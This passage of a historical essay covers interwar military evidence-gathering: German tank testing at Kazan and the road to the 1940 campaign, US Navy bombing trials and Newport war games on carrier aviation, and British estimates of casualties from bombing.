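The Reichswehr needed real tanks to answer the mechanical questions, and it hid them in the Soviet Union. The German and Soviet armies ran a tank school and testing ground, code-named Kama, at Kazan, about 800 km east of Moscow. Weapons and Warfare dates the school to 1926 and the arrival of the first German tanks to 1929. Six of these weighed 23 tons and had 75 mm guns, and three weighed 12 tons and had 37 mm guns. The Red Army also lent some British Carden-Loyd light tanks. Krupp, Daimler and M.A.N. sent engineers to live at the base and work on prototypes, while German and Soviet officers trained together.

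The army could therefore gather evidence on engines, driving and gunnery at Kama, but nine tanks were far too few to show how a division would move or fight, so it still depended on dummies and maps for that. The German bases in the Soviet Union trained fewer than a thousand Germans in total, according to the history website Brewminate. They closed in 1933, when Hitler no longer saw a need to hide rearmament there.

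Johnson claims in War on the Rocks that the work at Kazan led to the Panzers I to IV, and that Hitler could not have launched his wars without the technical results of the cooperation. The first claim does not establish the second, which depends on how quickly German firms could have caught up after 1933 without Kama. His argument that testing a few prototypes was cheap is better supported. It also left Germany without a large stock of ageing tanks like the French Renaults.

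### What the Germans took from Britain

The Germans closely followed foreign armies' public tests of real tanks. They reported on French manoeuvres from 1922 and British ones from 1924, and by 1929 they had also studied American and Soviet armour. German military journals printed translations of British writing on tanks.

Historians still dispute how much Germany owed to British theorists. Azar Gat argues that the British influence was early and lasting. He cites a 1927 memorandum by Werner von Fritsch, later commander-in-chief of the army, who expected fast tanks to become the decisive offensive weapon and to work best in independent units such as tank brigades. Guderian cited both Fuller and the 1935 British exercises in an August 1936 article, and even Vardi accepts that the British writers deeply influenced Guderian.

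Vardi denies that they did the same for the army as a whole. Liddell Hart wanted tanks to paralyse an enemy by disrupting his command, whereas German officers wanted them to help destroy his forces in battle. A German study of late 1928 criticised the "extreme wing" of the English school for leaving out infantry and preferred French views. In January 1936 Beck thought French tank organisation especially worth studying because British units seemed partly designed for colonial warfare. Vardi also warns against relying on the memoir Guderian wrote after the war, largely under Liddell Hart's influence.

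These objections count more against the idea that the Germans copied a British theory than against the idea that they learned from British trials, because an army can borrow a method from people whose aims it rejects. General Wilhelm Adam, the chief of staff before Beck, devoted much of his report on the 1932 British tank exercises to how motorised and other troops worked together and how tank units with radios performed. He wrote that an exercise set up for a particular purpose must not lead to false tactical conclusions, and that the tanks could not have destroyed the whole 3rd Division without an infantry attack at the same time. Yet he told commanders to think in "tank time", because holding tanks to the pace of other troops would probably cause disastrous delays.

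### The first armoured divisions

By 1933 the army's official doctrine covered tanks, though the army barely had any. *Truppenführung*, the field manual that Beck largely wrote, allowed tanks to attack alongside the infantry or from another direction. It warned that keeping them too close to the infantry would waste their speed. Where tanks attacked, the other arms were to adapt to their needs. The manual also insisted on constant communication between arms, and Vardi thinks this habit led the Germans to put voice radios in tanks.

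In August 1935 General Oswald Lutz, who headed the motorised troops, tested the first armoured division in the field. It had 13,000 men, more than 4,000 wheeled vehicles and almost 500 tracked ones, though Weapons and Warfare notes that the exercise relied heavily on simulation. The army officially formed its first three armoured, or panzer, divisions that October, and they became operational in 1937. From the beginning they included motorised infantry, artillery and anti-tank guns as well as tanks.

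Many senior officers doubted that these divisions would work. According to a biography of Guderian that Murray cites, the future Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt told Guderian after one tank experiment that it was "all nonsense". General Friedrich Fromm, who ran the army's general administrative office, wanted tanks only for infantry support. He had practical reasons, since the civilian economy could not provide enough vehicles for a large motorised force. In October 1936 the army was often receiving fewer than half the tanks it had ordered. Because the army was limited to 36 divisions, each extra armoured division also meant one fewer infantry division. In the summer of 1936 the General Staff's organisation section and the infantry divisions asked for no more panzer divisions for the time being.

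Beck's doubts came partly from the British Mobile Force exercise of September 1934, which led him to conclude that the Germans had "somewhat exaggerated" the value of independent armoured formations. He also thought that fast tanks were, for the moment, much less fit for their task than slow infantry tanks, and cited French exercises in support. But the French had used only infantry tanks in those exercises, so the results could not show how the two types compared. Beck relied on weak evidence, as British leaders had after the Mobile Force exercise.

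The German army nevertheless formed its armoured divisions a year later. Beck wanted infantry commanders to control tanks during the first assault, when artillery, smoke and infantry had to work closely together, and to release the tanks after the breakthrough. He was therefore less hostile to armour than Guderian's admirers later made him seem. In January 1936 his staff admitted that its plans for armoured formations rested "merely on theoretical foundations" and needed practical experience to confirm them. In effect the army built enough divisions to learn from and put off deciding how many more it wanted.

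Officers were still arguing over how to use tanks in January 1938. In a paper that month, a corps headquarters wrote that it was wrong to tie tanks to the speed of the infantry, but that tanks alone could not decide a battle.

### Poland and the victory of May 1940

The invasion of Poland in September 1939 provided the experience that Beck's staff had lacked. In 1936 the army had planned light mechanised divisions for traditional cavalry tasks such as outflanking the enemy and closing encirclements. In Poland they proved to have too few tanks, and by May 1940 the army had converted all four into panzer divisions, bringing the total to ten. It had also created armoured groups, each able to command several armoured corps, as the US War Department's *The German Armored Army* explains. Commanders reported failures as well as successes, and the army spent the winter retraining, particularly its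 infantry. Vardi concludes that only combat made significant changes to doctrine possible.

War games helped shape the plan for the attack on France. Wong writes that General Franz Halder, by then chief of staff, ordered dozens of them. Lieutenant Colonel Ulrich Liss, an expert on Western armies, played the Allied commander and reacted slowly to a German thrust through the Ardennes forest. This helped persuade Halder to make that thrust the main effort, and the real Allied response was slow too. But according to the Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940*, the preface to a leading German study credits Hitler's intervention for the final adoption of the plan, which Halder had at first opposed.

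That study is Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2013), first published in 1995 as the official German history of the campaign. Frieser concluded that German leaders had expected years of fighting, as in 1914–18, and had prepared the economy and the army accordingly. He had begun by accepting the usual view that Germany planned a lightning war from the start. French defeat was not inevitable, and both sides had sound armies and plans.

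Much of the advance's speed came from disobedience. On 14 May, the day after his troops crossed the Meuse, Guderian turned west against Halder's instructions, without waiting to secure his bridgehead. Weapons and Warfare argues that the high command lost control of the battle for a time and repeatedly tried to slow the panzers, finally with the halt order of 24 May. Murray also stresses "contingency and fragility" in the title of his essay on the campaign.

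The military historian Lloyd Clark believes the French could have disrupted or even stopped the German advance if they had massed their tanks in combined-arms divisions, according to *Blitzkrieg*, a New York Journal of Books review of his work. The criticism is fair for the many French tanks scattered among the infantry, but France already had several armoured and light mechanised divisions.

Germany could exploit a breakthrough because its army had judged tanks well. It had combined them with other arms, given them radios and trained its officers to act without waiting for orders. It based most of these decisions on evidence available in the 1930s, so they were sound whatever happened on the Meuse. They don't by themselves explain why the breakthrough defeated France in six weeks, which also depended on French mistakes and on Guderian's gamble. With the same divisions and doctrine, Germany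 might have faced the long war its leaders expected.

In 1941 Germany attacked the Soviet Union expecting to win quickly. Frieser, as Weapons and Warfare quotes him, calls the French campaign "an improvised but successful Blitzkrieg" and the Russian one planned but unsuccessful. Murray argues that since the 1920s the Germans had prepared to win a war in Central Europe, and that they lacked the supply system and intelligence to fight on a much larger scale.

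## How did the US Navy judge carrier aircraft before it had a carrier fleet?

In 1921 the US Navy owned aircraft but had no ship that could take them into battle. Its first aircraft carrier, USS Langley, was a converted coal ship. No aeroplane landed on her at sea until October 1922, and she joined the fleet only at the end of 1924, with eight aircraft. Two large carriers, Lexington and Saratoga, followed late in 1927. Until then, American officers had to judge carrier aircraft from bombing tests on unwanted warships and from games at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. The bombing tests got more publicity, but the games had more influence on the carriers that the Navy built.

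### Bombing the Ostfriesland

When the Allies divided up the surrendered German fleet, the United States took the battleship Ostfriesland, a cruiser, three destroyers and six submarines, and had to destroy or disarm them by 9 August 1921. The Navy planned to attack them with small bombs first and work up to 2,000-pound ones, inspecting the larger ships after each attack.

Brigadier General William "Billy" Mitchell of the Army Air Service instead wanted to merge Army and Navy aviation into one independent service on the British model, and he argued that aircraft had made surface navies obsolete. Captain Alfred Johnson, who commanded the aircraft during the tests, describes Mitchell's campaign from the Navy's side in *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes*.

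The minutes of the planning conferences, in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (1921), show that the two services wanted different things from the tests. Mitchell warned that once his crews got going they would want to follow up their attacks and "push it". Captain Watts of the Navy replied that this was fine for someone who wanted to destroy a ship, but the Navy wanted "to determine the effect". He had already objected to dropping a 2,000-pound bomb on a destroyer, because it would sink at once and nobody would learn how many smaller bombs it could survive. Mitchell complained that his crews had never bombed a vessel of any kind, and regretted that the Navy Department had ruled out torpedoes.

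The Ostfriesland lay at anchor about 70 miles offshore, with no crew to pump out water or fire back. Aircraft bombed her from 1,200 to 2,000 feet in good summer weather, and a line of destroyers marked the route from the coast. Captain Johnson gave the results in *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (1921). On 20 July the aircraft dropped 52 bombs weighing 250 to 600 pounds and scored 13 hits. By morning the ship was three feet down at the stern, with water in her engine and boiler rooms. Five bombs of about 1,000 pounds then scored three hits without doing vital damage. The Army then dropped seven 2,000-pound bombs. None hit, but three burst close alongside, and she rolled over and sank 22 minutes after the first of them fell. Johnson's figures total 64 bombs and 16 hits. The Navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised the Secretary of the Navy, later counted 69 bombs and 16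 hits.

The bombs that narrowly missed the ships did the serious damage. An explosion on an open deck loses most of its force to the air, but water confines a blast beneath the hull and drives it against the ship's side. Earlier that year, a 100-pound bomb had fallen in the sea near a minesweeper, and the shock had travelled up the ship's water pipes and damaged its condenser. After discussing the accident, Johnson and Mitchell had agreed that near misses would probably hurt the target ships more than direct hits.

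The Navy learned less from the Ostfriesland bombing test than it had hoped. According to *Billy Mitchell and the Ostfriesland Part 3*, on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, Army aircraft ignored signals to stop bombing so that inspectors could board. The plan also called for the Navy to drop the first three 2,000-pound bombs, but Mitchell ordered his own crews to attack first. No bomb of that size hit the deck, so nobody learned what a deck hit would do.

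Mitchell told Congress that the sinking of the battleship had proved "beyond a doubt" that enough aircraft could defend the country against invasion (Orr, 2021, *100 Years Later*). General John Pershing, the Army's most senior officer, hoped that nobody would treat a test on an obsolete battleship as proof about modern ones. The Joint Army and Navy Board pointed out that the ship could not manoeuvre, shoot back or repair damage. It concluded in August that the battleship remained the nation's chief defence at sea, but that developing aviation was essential (New Zealand Times, 1921, *Battleship Supreme*).

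The board was right about the conditions, and Mitchell was right that many naval officers had thought the ship unsinkable from the air. The test proved that bombs could sink an anchored, unmanned battleship, but it was poor evidence about how often aircraft would hit a moving one. A less famous trial three weeks earlier had tested that directly. The Navy steered its old battleship Iowa by radio somewhere within 25,000 square miles of sea, and naval aircraft found her in just under two hours, according to the Navy chronology on HistoryCentral. They dropped 80 dummy bombs from 4,000 feet and hit her twice. In the crews' defense, Johnson calculated that the same bombs would have scored 15 hits on a ship with the Ostfriesland's larger deck.

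The Navy's chronology dates the law that created its Bureau of Aeronautics to 12 July 1921, nine days before the ship sank. The sinking therefore cannot have caused this reform, although popular accounts credit it with doing so and Orr writes that Congress created the bureau in the aftermath.

Only the lightest aircraft could land on a carrier when Johnson made his own forecast that October, and he expected naval aviation on the high seas to be limited to fighters, scouts and aircraft that observed the fall of shells. He judged that ships more than 200 miles from shore would be safe until heavy bombers could operate from carriers. He described the technology of the time accurately and urged the Navy to build carriers, but he had no method for predicting how the technology would develop, and wrote that "one man's guess is as good as another's."

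### The Washington and the dispute of 1925

The Washington Naval Treaty gave the Navy a modern hull to test. The battleship Washington was nearly 76 per cent complete when work stopped in February 1922, and the treaty barred the Navy from finishing her, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington (BB-47), construction canceled 1922*. In November 1924 the Navy set off charges in the water around her to imitate large bombs, and set off others against her side to imitate torpedoes.

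According to the General Board's account, as summarised in TIME's *Direct Hits*, some outer compartments flooded, but the inner hull held and the ship never listed more than five degrees. Candles on her deck stayed alight. She floated for four days, through a gale, with nobody pumping or plugging leaks, and sank only after 14 hits from 14-inch shells. Two aircraft also each dropped a 1,440-pound armour-piercing shell, with no explosive in it, from 4,000 feet. One missed after eight trial runs. The other hit on its fourth run, but the shell failed to pierce the deck.

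Mitchell told a House committee in February 1925 that the tests were "an absolute farce", Papers Past's *Scandal Developing* reports. He said that the Navy had exploded only three 1,000-pound charges near the ship, too far away to hurt her, and that the charges against the hull weighed just 100 pounds each. TIME's *Army Navy Versunken* had reported that the charges in the water weighed 2,000 pounds. The Navy kept the details secret because no other country had been able to test so modern a ship. Keeping them from foreign navies was sensible, but the secrecy left Congress unable to check either version.

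The two sides disagreed just as widely about accuracy. Mitchell claimed that an aeroplane would score about 70 per cent hits under ordinary conditions. The General Board cited the Iowa trial and a British one in which 114 bombs, dropped from 5,000 to 12,000 feet, all missed the target ship Agamemnon. It explained that a bomb takes 28 seconds to fall from 12,000 feet, during which a ship steaming at 21 knots moves almost 1,000 feet. An aiming error of half a degree adds another 100 feet. This was a strong argument against high-altitude bombing, but it did not cover torpedoes. The Navy had tried those on four battleships steaming at 17 knots and found the results alarming, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Covered Wagon*.

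The Board had weaker evidence about defence against aircraft. It reported that anti-aircraft guns had hit a cloth target towed at 4,500 feet in three-quarters of trials. But in a fleet exercise that spring, 44 guns on 11 battleships fired 800 shots in six minutes and hit nothing, the Auckland Star (1925) reported. Neither trial was close to combat, but results this inconsistent were a poor reason to rely on the guns to protect a fleet.

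The General Board concluded that the battleship was "the element of ultimate force in the fleet". Another bombing test, on the battleship North Dakota, might have settled some of these questions, but the House committee voted down a proposal to ask for one. Mitchell kept attacking his superiors. Later in 1925, a court-martial convicted him of conduct prejudicial to good order, and he resigned.

Some admirals agreed with him about aircraft. William Sims, who had commanded American naval forces in Europe during the war, said in 1925 that the fleet with the larger air force would win any battle at sea, according to a newspaper report held by the National Library of New Zealand. Sims had once believed that carriers could achieve nothing without the support of a superior battleship force. *Carrier Evolution V* traces his change of mind to 1921, when he was president of the Naval War College and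 watched its war games.

### How a Newport game worked

Sims ordered new rules for aircraft soon after he returned to the Naval War College in 1919. Friedman's *Winning a Future War* (2018) gives the fullest account of what followed, based on the college's surviving war game records.

Students commanded rival fleets, usually Blue for the United States and Orange for Japan. On the large-scale chart, each player handed in a tracing of where his ships would go, and staff compared the tracings to see whether the fleets had met. If they had, play could move to a game board, where each move represented three minutes. Screens hid the enemy, and commanders on different ships could communicate only by written message, with delays for sending and decoding. The staff measured damage in hits by 14-inch shells, of which a ship like Lexington could take twelve.

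The 1923 rules set out what carrier aircraft could do, though the Navy had hardly any experience with them. A torpedo bomber flew at 95 knots and a fighter at 135. A fighter could take off every 15 seconds and a torpedo bomber every minute. Before landing aircraft, a carrier needed six minutes to steady herself into the wind. She could then land one every two minutes by day or every four by night. Each daytime landing had a 5 per cent chance of wrecking the aircraft, and each flight had a 4 per cent chance that the crew would never find the ship. Only half of the torpedoes ran properly. Two 100-pound bombs were enough to wreck a carrier's flight deck and stop her from launching or landing aircraft.

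Some of these numbers were guesses, and those for bombing were generous. The college assumed that one in four bombs dropped from 4,000 feet would hit a large ship. At that rate, the Iowa trial would have produced 20 hits instead of two. In 1924 the college acknowledged that its hit rates applied only to target practice, and cut them by 40 per cent for bombers facing a stronger force of fighters.

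The college calculated air combat with Lanchester's square law, which holds that a force's fighting strength is proportional to the square of its numbers. If 50 fighters met 40 torpedo bombers, their strengths were in the ratio 2,500 to 1,600, or 25 to 16. The staff removed a tenth of all the aircraft every nine minutes, in this case nine, and divided the losses in that ratio, with the weaker side taking the larger share. The bombers lost 5.5 and the fighters 3.5, which the staff rounded to six and four. They then repeated the calculation for the next nine minutes with 46 fighters and 34 bombers. The square law gave heavy weight to numbers, but the staff counted a torpedo bomber as equal to a fighter, an error that lasted in various forms until the war.

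### The convoy battle of 1924

In January and February 1924 the college played a game in which an Orange fleet tried to stop a Blue convoy sailing from Guam to the Philippines. Each side had one carrier. Blue's 19 tankers also carried 50 fighters on small take-off platforms, and its six battleships carried another 12. These fighters could take off from their ships but not land on them, so they had to land on the carrier or come down in the sea.

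Orange sent unarmed scouts to lure the Blue fighters away, but most of the Blue pilots ignored them. Twelve Orange bombers then attacked the Blue carrier while she was recovering aircraft. Fighters waiting to land joined the defence and shot down eight of the bombers, and the others missed. Orange attacked twice more over two days without a hit, and one of those attacks faced more than 50 fighters.

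Blue found the Orange carrier on the second day and dropped 66 bombs. Eight hit and demolished her flight deck, so the Orange aircraft still in the air had nowhere to land. But Blue also lost aircraft because of its constant patrols. Its carrier could not take fighters aboard fast enough, and 17 ran out of fuel and ditched, though their pilots survived.

The game's soundest finding was the loss of the 17 fighters. The rules fixed the chances of hitting a ship or shooting down a bomber, but the fighter loss depended only on how long an aircraft could stay up, how many were waiting to land and how quickly the carrier could land them, all of which a navy could measure. Captain Harris Laning, who headed the Tactics Department, added that a fleet in the western Pacific could not easily replace lost aircraft and would have to bring very large numbers with it.

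Another game, for the class of 1925, pitted two large American carriers against six small British ones carrying the same total number of aircraft. The American players wrecked four British flight decks but lost both of their own, which left the British in control of the air. Students concluded from these games that a carrier might get only one chance to strike, and should launch as many aircraft as possible when that chance came. Many of the students were not aviators. The Hoover Institution notes that William Halsey, a destroyer officer who later led carrier forces against Japan, left the college wanting flight training.

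### What the games projected, and what they did not

The college revised its rules every year. It asked the fleet and the Navy's technical bureaux for comments, and took part in the discussions after exercises. The figures for landing on a carrier in daylight show how far this feedback changed the game:

| Rules of | Time between landings | Chance of wrecking the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 2 minutes | 5% |
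| 1925 | 2 minutes | 3.3% |
| 1929 | 1 minute | 3% |
| 1933 | 30 seconds | 1% |

Fleet data could also lower the college's estimates. A dive bomber descends steeply towards its target before releasing its bomb, which makes it much more accurate than an aircraft bombing from level flight. The 1931 rules gave dive bombers up to a 54 per cent chance of hitting a large ship. In gunnery exercises between 1929 and 1933, they hit practice targets 37.5 per cent of the time. The college lowered its figure to 40 per cent in 1933, to 28 per cent in 1936 to allow for the confusion of war, and to 16 per cent in 1937.

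Crews who timed real landings gave the college new information. But fleet umpires used the college's own rules to decide losses in exercises at sea, so their rulings reflected its assumptions and were not independent evidence.

According to Friedman's detailed chapters, the students mostly played with the aircraft of the day. From 1926 the rules used the performance of aircraft then in American service, and normally gave the Japanese and British aircraft that were just as good. On the advice of naval aviators, the college also kept the penalties for breakdowns severe. There were exceptions, such as long-range flying boats modelled on a German design. Readers sometimes assume that the students played with future aircraft, and Friedman encourages this in his introduction, where he writes that the rules dramatically reduced some limitations of existing aircraft.

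The games projected the size of the air force and the length of the war. Students handled dozens of carrier aircraft when the fleet could put eight to sea, and fought for weeks across an ocean instead of for one afternoon. In a 1933 game, the Blue fleet fought its way to the southern Philippines and arrived stronger than Orange. But torpedoes had damaged most of its battleships, which had to keep pumping to stay afloat. Blue had no dry dock within reach, whereas Orange could repair its ships at home. The college's president sent the analysis to the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's professional head. By 1935 the joint war plan had dropped the immediate relief of the Philippines in favour of a step-by-step advance through the islands. Friedman doubts that the planners would have won acceptance for the change without the game.

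### Reeves and the Langley

Captain Joseph Reeves, a battleship gunnery specialist, almost certainly commanded Blue's aircraft in the convoy game. He left the college in the summer of 1925 and took a course for aviation observers. In September he took command of the battle fleet's aircraft, which at sea meant the eight on Langley.

He gave his pilots a questionnaire known as the "Thousand and One Questions". In November he told them that the ship would carry 14 aircraft, and later more. Landing was the obstacle, because the crew had to push each aircraft to a slow lift and lower it into the hangar before the next could approach. In December 1925, recovering and stowing ten aircraft took 35 minutes, which observers thought excellent.

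Reeves had the crew push each aircraft to the front of the flight deck after it landed and leave it there while the next one came in, an arrangement that became known as a deck park. Arresting gear stopped the landing aircraft short of a wire barrier, which protected the parked aircraft if a pilot failed to stop. When all the aircraft were aboard, the crew pushed them back to the stern, ready to take off again. Langley had a barrier by June 1926, and by August the interval between landings was down to 90 seconds. Reeves expected to double the ship's air group to 28.

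The time each landing took limited how many aircraft a carrier could operate. Suppose each aircraft can stay up for two hours and the whole group is in the air at once. The last pilot must land before his fuel runs out, so the carrier can operate no more aircraft than it can recover in 120 minutes. At 3.5 minutes per landing, the limit is 34 aircraft. At two minutes it is 60, and at 90 seconds it is 80. These are upper limits, because a real mission uses most of the fuel flying to the target and back. If only half an hour remains for landing, the limits fall to 8, 15 and 20.

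Deck and hangar space also limited how many aircraft a carrier could operate. Langley could never have held 80 aircraft, however quickly they landed, and parked aircraft took up room that others needed for taking off and landing. Under the college's 1936 rules, a carrier with half its aircraft on deck could launch and land at the same time. With three-quarters on deck it could do either but not both, and with all of them on deck it could only launch. At the 30-second interval of the 1933 rules, the two-hour formula allows 240 aircraft, so by then space was a much tighter limit than landing rate.

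The new method was more dangerous, and pilots resented a non-pilot telling them to accept the risk. Friedman argues that only the games could have persuaded Reeves that the risk was worth taking. This is an inference, since Reeves left no record of what he thought of the games, but he had seen fighters ditch because they could not land quickly enough, and he then set out to speed up landings. He achieved most of the gain by changing operating practice on the same slow ship.

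### Ranger, Fleet Problem IX and Yorktown

The Washington treaty left the Navy 69,000 tons for carriers beyond Lexington and Saratoga. It could build three ships of 23,000 tons or five of 13,800. In 1927 the president of the Naval War College, Rear Admiral William Pratt, advised on the choice using evidence from the college's war games and from a study by Lieutenant Forrest Sherman, who had moved cardboard aircraft around model decks. Pratt mainly argued that the fleet could never have enough aircraft. He leaned towards the 23,000-ton ships, provided that the Navy could add many small carriers outside the treaty limits. But the Navy's ship designers thought small carriers impracticable, so his argument for more aircraft ended up favouring the five 13,800-ton ships. The General Board recommended them that September.

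The first was Ranger. Her designers gave up speed and armour to fit in more aircraft, and she made 29.6 knots, against 33 for the converted battlecruisers. Friedman is inconsistent about her origins. One of his captions puts her design before any lessons from the games, but the letters he quotes from Pratt and Sherman show that the games helped shape her.

By 1931, before the small carrier Ranger was finished, she was already unpopular. The Navy's mistake in ordering her likely came from the rules of the Naval War College's war games. When players argued for many small carriers in the mid-1920s, the rules had each torpedo bomber take two minutes to take off. One ship therefore needed an hour to launch a strike of 30, and several ships could launch it much sooner. By 1929, Reeves's methods had cut the interval to 15 seconds, so one large carrier could launch the same strike in under eight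 minutes. The college had treated the interval as a fixed property of carriers, when it depended on how they were operated.

The Navy could now test real carriers in the Fleet Problems, its large annual exercises. *Carrier Evolution VI* describes Fleet Problem IX, held early in 1929, in which Saratoga and Langley fought on one side and Lexington on the other. Saratoga left the slow battleships and launched a surprise air attack on the Panama Canal, which succeeded even though the defenders had more fighters. This was the first demonstration of what a fast carrier could do on her own, and it suggested that speed was worth more than Ranger's designers had allowed. But this was only one exercise, and umpires ruled on the results. In a March 1930 problem, the fleet treated a carrier and her escorting cruisers and destroyers as one striking force.

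The next carrier design drew on both kinds of evidence. Many officers wanted another carrier to accompany the battleships and protect their spotting aircraft. Laning, by then the college's president, argued against this. The college reported that carriers in its games had almost always lost their flight decks when they stayed within sight of their own battleships. In 1931 the General Board chose two fast, protected ships of about 20,000 tons, which became Yorktown and Enterprise.

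The games also influenced how these ships were designed to cope with damage. Under the 1928 rules, even a temporary repair to a deck wrecked by a 1,000-pound bomb took 20 days. The designers therefore put arresting gear at both ends of the flight deck and a catapult in the hangar, so that a damaged ship could still land and launch some aircraft. They also kept Ranger's light wooden deck, which Sherman had wanted because a crew could patch it quickly. The 1937 rules cut the time for minor repairs to 12 hours. During the war, Enterprise's crew repaired her deck repeatedly and kept her fighting. The college was right that bombs would often wreck flight decks, but the Navy's response made the college's estimates of repair time obsolete.

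### What the games got wrong

Laning admitted in the early 1930s that nobody could be sure what aircraft would accomplish until they knew how many planes anti-aircraft guns would shoot down and how air battles would go. The college never resolved either question.

The 1935 rules counted two machine guns as equal to one heavy gun, although machine guns had a much shorter range. Under the 1937 tables, one battleship's guns could destroy three aircraft in a formation of five. By 1939 the fleet was shooting at radio-controlled drones, which often survived shell bursts that should have destroyed them, but the last peacetime rules still used the old tables.

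The rules for air combat were worse. The 1938 rules assumed that fighters attacking half as many bombers would lose 30 per cent of their own number and shoot down 20 per cent of the bombers. In the Second World War, bombers rarely shot down many fighters. Friedman found no sign that the college had based its rules on data from the First World War, the Spanish Civil War or Japan's war in China, though such data may not have been available. Players also had no radar to direct their fighters, so carriers looked more fragile in the games than they proved once controllers could use radar to guide fighters to an incoming raid.

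Other errors made attacking aircraft seem more effective than they were. Under the 1928 rules, three-quarters of air-dropped torpedoes were assumed to run properly, and half of those to hit a large ship in good conditions. At Midway in June 1942, the Japanese defenders wiped out the American torpedo squadrons.

In its war games, the college also played the Japanese as if they were Americans with Japanese ships. This worked well for tactics, since players on the Orange (Japanese) side chose risky night torpedo attacks because the situation called for them. It failed on pilot training. The games had shown that aircraft losses would be enormous, and the United States trained pilots in large numbers. American officers assumed Japan was doing the same, but by late 1944 the Japanese carriers had so few trained pilots that their admirals used the carriers as bait at Leyte Gulf. Halsey, whose orders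 made the carriers his main target, went after them. Nobody at the college had foreseen suicide attacks either.

The games lost influence after 1934. The college became part of the Navy's school system that year, and Pratt had already retired as Chief of Naval Operations. The Secretary of the Navy asked for five design projects to be ranked, and in July 1938 a new carrier came last. Congress funded no carriers in the programmes for the next two fiscal years, while the Navy concentrated on new battleships. The programme grew to 11 carriers only after France fell in 1940, and planners arrived at that number largely by scaling up every type of ship.

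### The British and Japanese navies

Britain began with far more practical experience with carriers than the United States. The Royal Navy commissioned Argus, the first ship with a full-length flight deck, in September 1918, and had more carrier tonnage than the Americans for most of the period. Japan's Hosho, which entered service in December 1922, was the first completed ship designed from the start as a carrier.

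The Americans had no access to British operating experience and sometimes misread what they could see. Britain converted two 20,000-ton warships because they were the only suitable hulls it had, but Sherman took the choice as a sign that British officers thought 20,000 tons was the best size for a carrier.

British carriers nevertheless went to war with small air groups and some poorly performing aircraft, partly because the Royal Air Force controlled the aircraft on British ships until 1937. Naval types had to compete with the air force's own for money and factories. The Royal Navy also expected to fight mainly other carriers, whereas the Americans expected to meet aircraft flying from Japanese-held islands. The Royal Navy kept its aircraft inside armoured hangars and saw carriers mainly as support for the battle fleet. Armoured decks kept out Japanese suicide aircraft that set American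 hangars on fire, but a carrier needed months in a dockyard if a heavy bomb broke through, as happened to HMS Illustrious. Johnson blamed the Royal Air Force for the decline of British naval aviation, and the dates fit, but he had spent years fighting Mitchell's plan for the same arrangement in the United States.

The Japanese Navy kept control of its own aircraft, built a powerful carrier striking force, and flew carrier aircraft that could match many land-based types. But its reserves were weak. It trained too few pilots to replace heavy losses, and carriers damaged in one battle could miss the next. Shokaku and Zuikaku fought in the Coral Sea in May 1942, and both missed Midway a month later. At Midway, three American carriers had about as many aircraft as four Japanese ones because the Americans parked aircraft on the flight deck.

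Friedman attributes the difference largely to Newport, because neither rival worked through a long Pacific campaign. But the Japanese had used war games since the nineteenth century, so gaming alone cannot explain it. Wong notes that Japanese games between the wars took on a "deterministic quality". American industry could also replace ships and aircraft on a scale that Japan could not match, however good its war games were. Newport's advantage was that it replayed much the same Pacific war year after year, with new players and updated rules, so heavy aircraft losses recurred too often for anyone to dismiss them as bad luck in one game.

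## Why were bombers expected to do more than they could?

The US Navy learned from its war games to expect heavy aircraft losses. Advocates of strategic bombing, which means attacking an enemy's industry and cities instead of its forces in the field, had no such record to learn from. The Royal Air Force (RAF) and the US Army Air Corps still built their plans around strategic bombing, and both expected more from bombers than bombers delivered before 1944.

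### The case for the bomber

Sir Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF through the 1920s, reasoned that an army had to beat the enemy's army before it could reach the enemy's factories, while a bomber could fly over that army and attack them directly. He expected most bombers to get through because defenders could not guard the whole sky. In a 1928 paper to his fellow service chiefs, he proposed attacking "the centres of production, transportation and communication" (quoted in Webster and Frankland's 1961 British official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*). He argued that the enemy would have to pull back aircraft to protect these targets, and that the stronger side would win control of the air without hunting down the enemy's air force. Trenchard denied that bombing alone could win a war, though Webster and Frankland think some of his arguments came close to claiming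 it could. The RAF's plan of the mid-1920s followed from his reasoning, with 35 bomber squadrons and 17 fighter squadrons at home.

The other service chiefs disagreed. Milne, for the army, replied that nobody could foresee how far defence against aircraft would develop. He expected the stronger air force to win by beating the weaker one, as armies did on the ground.

Instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School, which trained American air officers, put less weight on civilian morale. They taught that a modern economy depends on a few essential industries, such as electric power, and that bombers flying by day could pick these out and destroy them. The bombers would protect themselves by flying in close formation. According to *Ground Control of Army Air Corps Interceptors in the 1930's* (Groves, 1985), the school taught in its 1930 text that a well-flown formation needed no escort unless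 enemy fighters outnumbered it by more than two to one.

This view of the machines was defensible in 1930, because bombers were catching up with fighters in speed and nobody could detect a raid much beyond the range of human eyes and ears. The theory depended on both conditions lasting.

### Fifty casualties per ton

British ministries needed casualty estimates to decide how many hospital beds to prepare. Richard Titmuss, the official historian of wartime social policy, explains in *The Expected Attack* how these estimates were made. German aeroplanes raided London eighteen times in 1917 and 1918, causing 121 casualties per ton of bombs in the two daylight raids and 52 in the sixteen night raids. For the whole country over the whole war, the figure was 16. The Air Staff, which planned the RAF's operations, settled on 50 casualties per ton for crowded cities and assumed that a third of them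 would die.

In 1924 the Air Staff estimated that an enemy could drop 100 tons of bombs on London on the first day, 75 on the second and 50 on each day after that. At 50 casualties per ton, that gives 5,000, 3,750 and 2,500 casualties. In 1925 a government committee received a forecast of an attack by France with the same totals, starting with 1,700 killed and 3,300 wounded on the first day. Officials then raised the tonnage estimates but kept the figure of 50 casualties per ton.

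| Estimate made in | Tons expected in a day | Casualties at 50 per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 100 (first day) | 5,000 |
| 1934 | 150 (maximum) | 7,500 |
| 1937 | 644 | 32,200 |
| 1939 | 700 (average for a fortnight) | 35,000 |

The Air Staff reached 644 tons by assuming Germany had 1,710 bombers that could carry 2,250 tons a day. It subtracted a third for attacks on France, then made deductions for weather, defences and forced landings. Those were reasonable guesses about the German air force. The multiplier for casualties per ton was much weaker, because it came from eighteen raids, the heaviest of which dropped three tons on London. Applying it to 644 tons meant assuming that the six-hundredth ton would hurt as many people as the third, although many people would by then have left or taken shelter.

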